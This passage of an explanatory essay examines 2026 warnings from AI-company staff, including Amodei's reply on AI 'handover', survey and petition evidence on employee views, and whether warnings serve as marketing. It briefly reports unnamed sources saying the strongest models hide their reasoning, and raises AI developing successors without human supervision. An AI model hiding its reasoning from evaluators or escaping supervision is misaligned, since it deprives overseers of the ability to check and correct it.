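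Amodei replied on X within hours. He denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and called the suggestion absurd. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, just as efficiency wouldn't justify autocracy. Amodei's main argument, as Castro (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, was that the report had blurred two questions: whether AI should govern society, and whether it should complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposed the first but thought the second often desirable because it could save lives. He also named cases where companies might need to slow or stop, including severe job losses and AI that develops its successors without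 adequate human supervision.

He then accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Alexandr Wang of Meta had just written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Axios told Castro that it stood by the report, which it said had covered Anthropic's response at length.

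Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the quotations. Wanting AI to make a medical decision is different from wanting it to run the country. The economy he describes in his essay comes closer to government, but he presented it as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his earlier remarks on the topic. According to Castro, however, he did cite other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight. All of these statements are public, so readers can compare them to work out what he thinks.

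His post didn't settle what his employees think, and he may not know. The only named person who described the wider community was Ball, who works for a competitor. He told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, adding, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." In an October lecture, he had been more careful to separate expecting a handover from wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this future because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Headlines about "surrendering free will" don't distinguish employees who expect a handover from those who want one.

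### What a count of views adds

Anecdotes can't show how common a view is. If 25 of a company's 1,000 researchers told a reporter that a model was unsafe, the article would be the same whether 250 researchers thought so and one in ten spoke, or 500 thought so and one in twenty spoke.

Employees who speak out are unlikely to be typical. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, which probably makes staff seem more worried than they are. Confidentiality and fear for their careers have the opposite effect, because worried employees also risk more by speaking. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

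A petition is slightly better evidence of how many staff are worried. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies backed the "pacing the frontier" petition. At least that many were willing to sign, so the worry isn't limited to a few malcontents. But the petition doesn't show what share of staff signed, or whether the others disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw it.

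Surveys also include people who disagree. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and a sample of American adults, and published the comparison in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The result shows that high expectations are normal among the staff who answered, not just the few who post about them. It also shows that insiders and outsiders differ about the future but hardly at all about the present. One explanation is that staff had seen stronger unreleased models. Another is that people who expect great things of AI are more likely to join an AI company. The first explanation has since become more plausible, because by late November an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis,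 which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. The proof is surely comparable to work that wins a Nobel Prize, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

The 91% also covers only staff who responded. If only 40% had answered, the true share across the company could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on the views of the rest. The lower figure is hard to believe because it requires every non-respondent to disagree, but non-response could bias the results on a more sensitive question. Staff who think a model is dangerous, for example, might well avoid telling their employer so in a survey.

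The poll was about capability, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that many employees doubt the strongest models can be released safely. To test that claim, an outside body would have to ask every researcher at a company anonymously whether they share that doubt, and publish the response rate with the answers.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sceptics see the warnings as a form of promotion, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the companies stood to gain and pointed to the coming share sales and the November elections. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it interviewed thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in setting their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics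 team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. President Trump has dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson noted that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models. She added that the public wants to know that AI development is safe, and that companies like OpenAI have to start with their own conduct.

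The sceptics' explanation fits some warnings much better than others. A chief executive who writes an essay describing the danger and then proposing rules his company can live with may be sincere or may be lobbying cleverly, and the essay alone can't settle which. The explanation fits Coxon's posts poorly, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and called for a pause just as they were preparing to sell shares. No marketing department would have chosen that message. His denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt" proves nothing, but the content of his posts supports it.

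A company can still benefit from a warning it didn't plan. The Associated Press found that the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to advertise their caution. So it helps to ask separately why someone spoke and how the employer used the statement. But some AI leaders complained privately to Axios that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash, which suggests that such talk is at best a risky way to sell AI.

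Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the developers "lousy messengers" on safety but says it would be foolish to ignore them. That seems right, but a messenger's reliability can vary from one subject to another.

### What staff can see and what they have to guess

An employee's advantage over outsiders is greatest for things that have already happened inside the company, such as a test result, the computing power a safety team received, or a launch date that moved forward. This advantage is smaller for predictions about next year's models, and smaller still for predictions about how governments and rivals will behave. Many of the 2026 warnings mix these kinds of claims.

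| Statement | What the speaker could observe | What the speaker had to guess or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: current models pose a low risk | Test results and known misbehaviour | Whether the tests would reveal a hidden danger |
| Hubinger: AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | How fast models are improving | Future inventions, and how companies and governments respond |
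| Unnamed sources: the strongest models hide their reasoning | The tests, if the source saw them | Why the models do it |
| Unnamed sources: executives will choose profits over safety | Earlier decisions about schedules and resources | What executives will do next time |
| Coxon: neither company is acting responsibly | Daily work at both companies | How much risk a responsible company may take |

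Hubinger's 10% is an honest report of what a well-informed person believes, but it isn't a measurement. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction, and other experts with the same test results could reasonably give a much lower or higher number. His statement that current models pose a low risk received less attention and has better support. METR agreed with it in an October review, though with reservations about Anthropic's methods.

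Staff have also forecast some subjects better than others. Anthropic's employees expected great discoveries from AI, and the discoveries are arriving early. They were less accurate about their own company, and many had spoken as if the original RSP's promise to pause were permanent. People who work on a model learn what it can do, but not how the board will act when the model is worth billions of dollars.

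An outsider who gets to question an employee should therefore start with specific past events, such as whether a planned test was finished before the launch or whether the safety team got the computing power it was promised. These questions can be answered with facts, while "Do you think your company is safe?" is likely to draw a forecast or a reassurance. If the employee isn't allowed to answer, an evaluator or regulator with access can put the same questions to the company.
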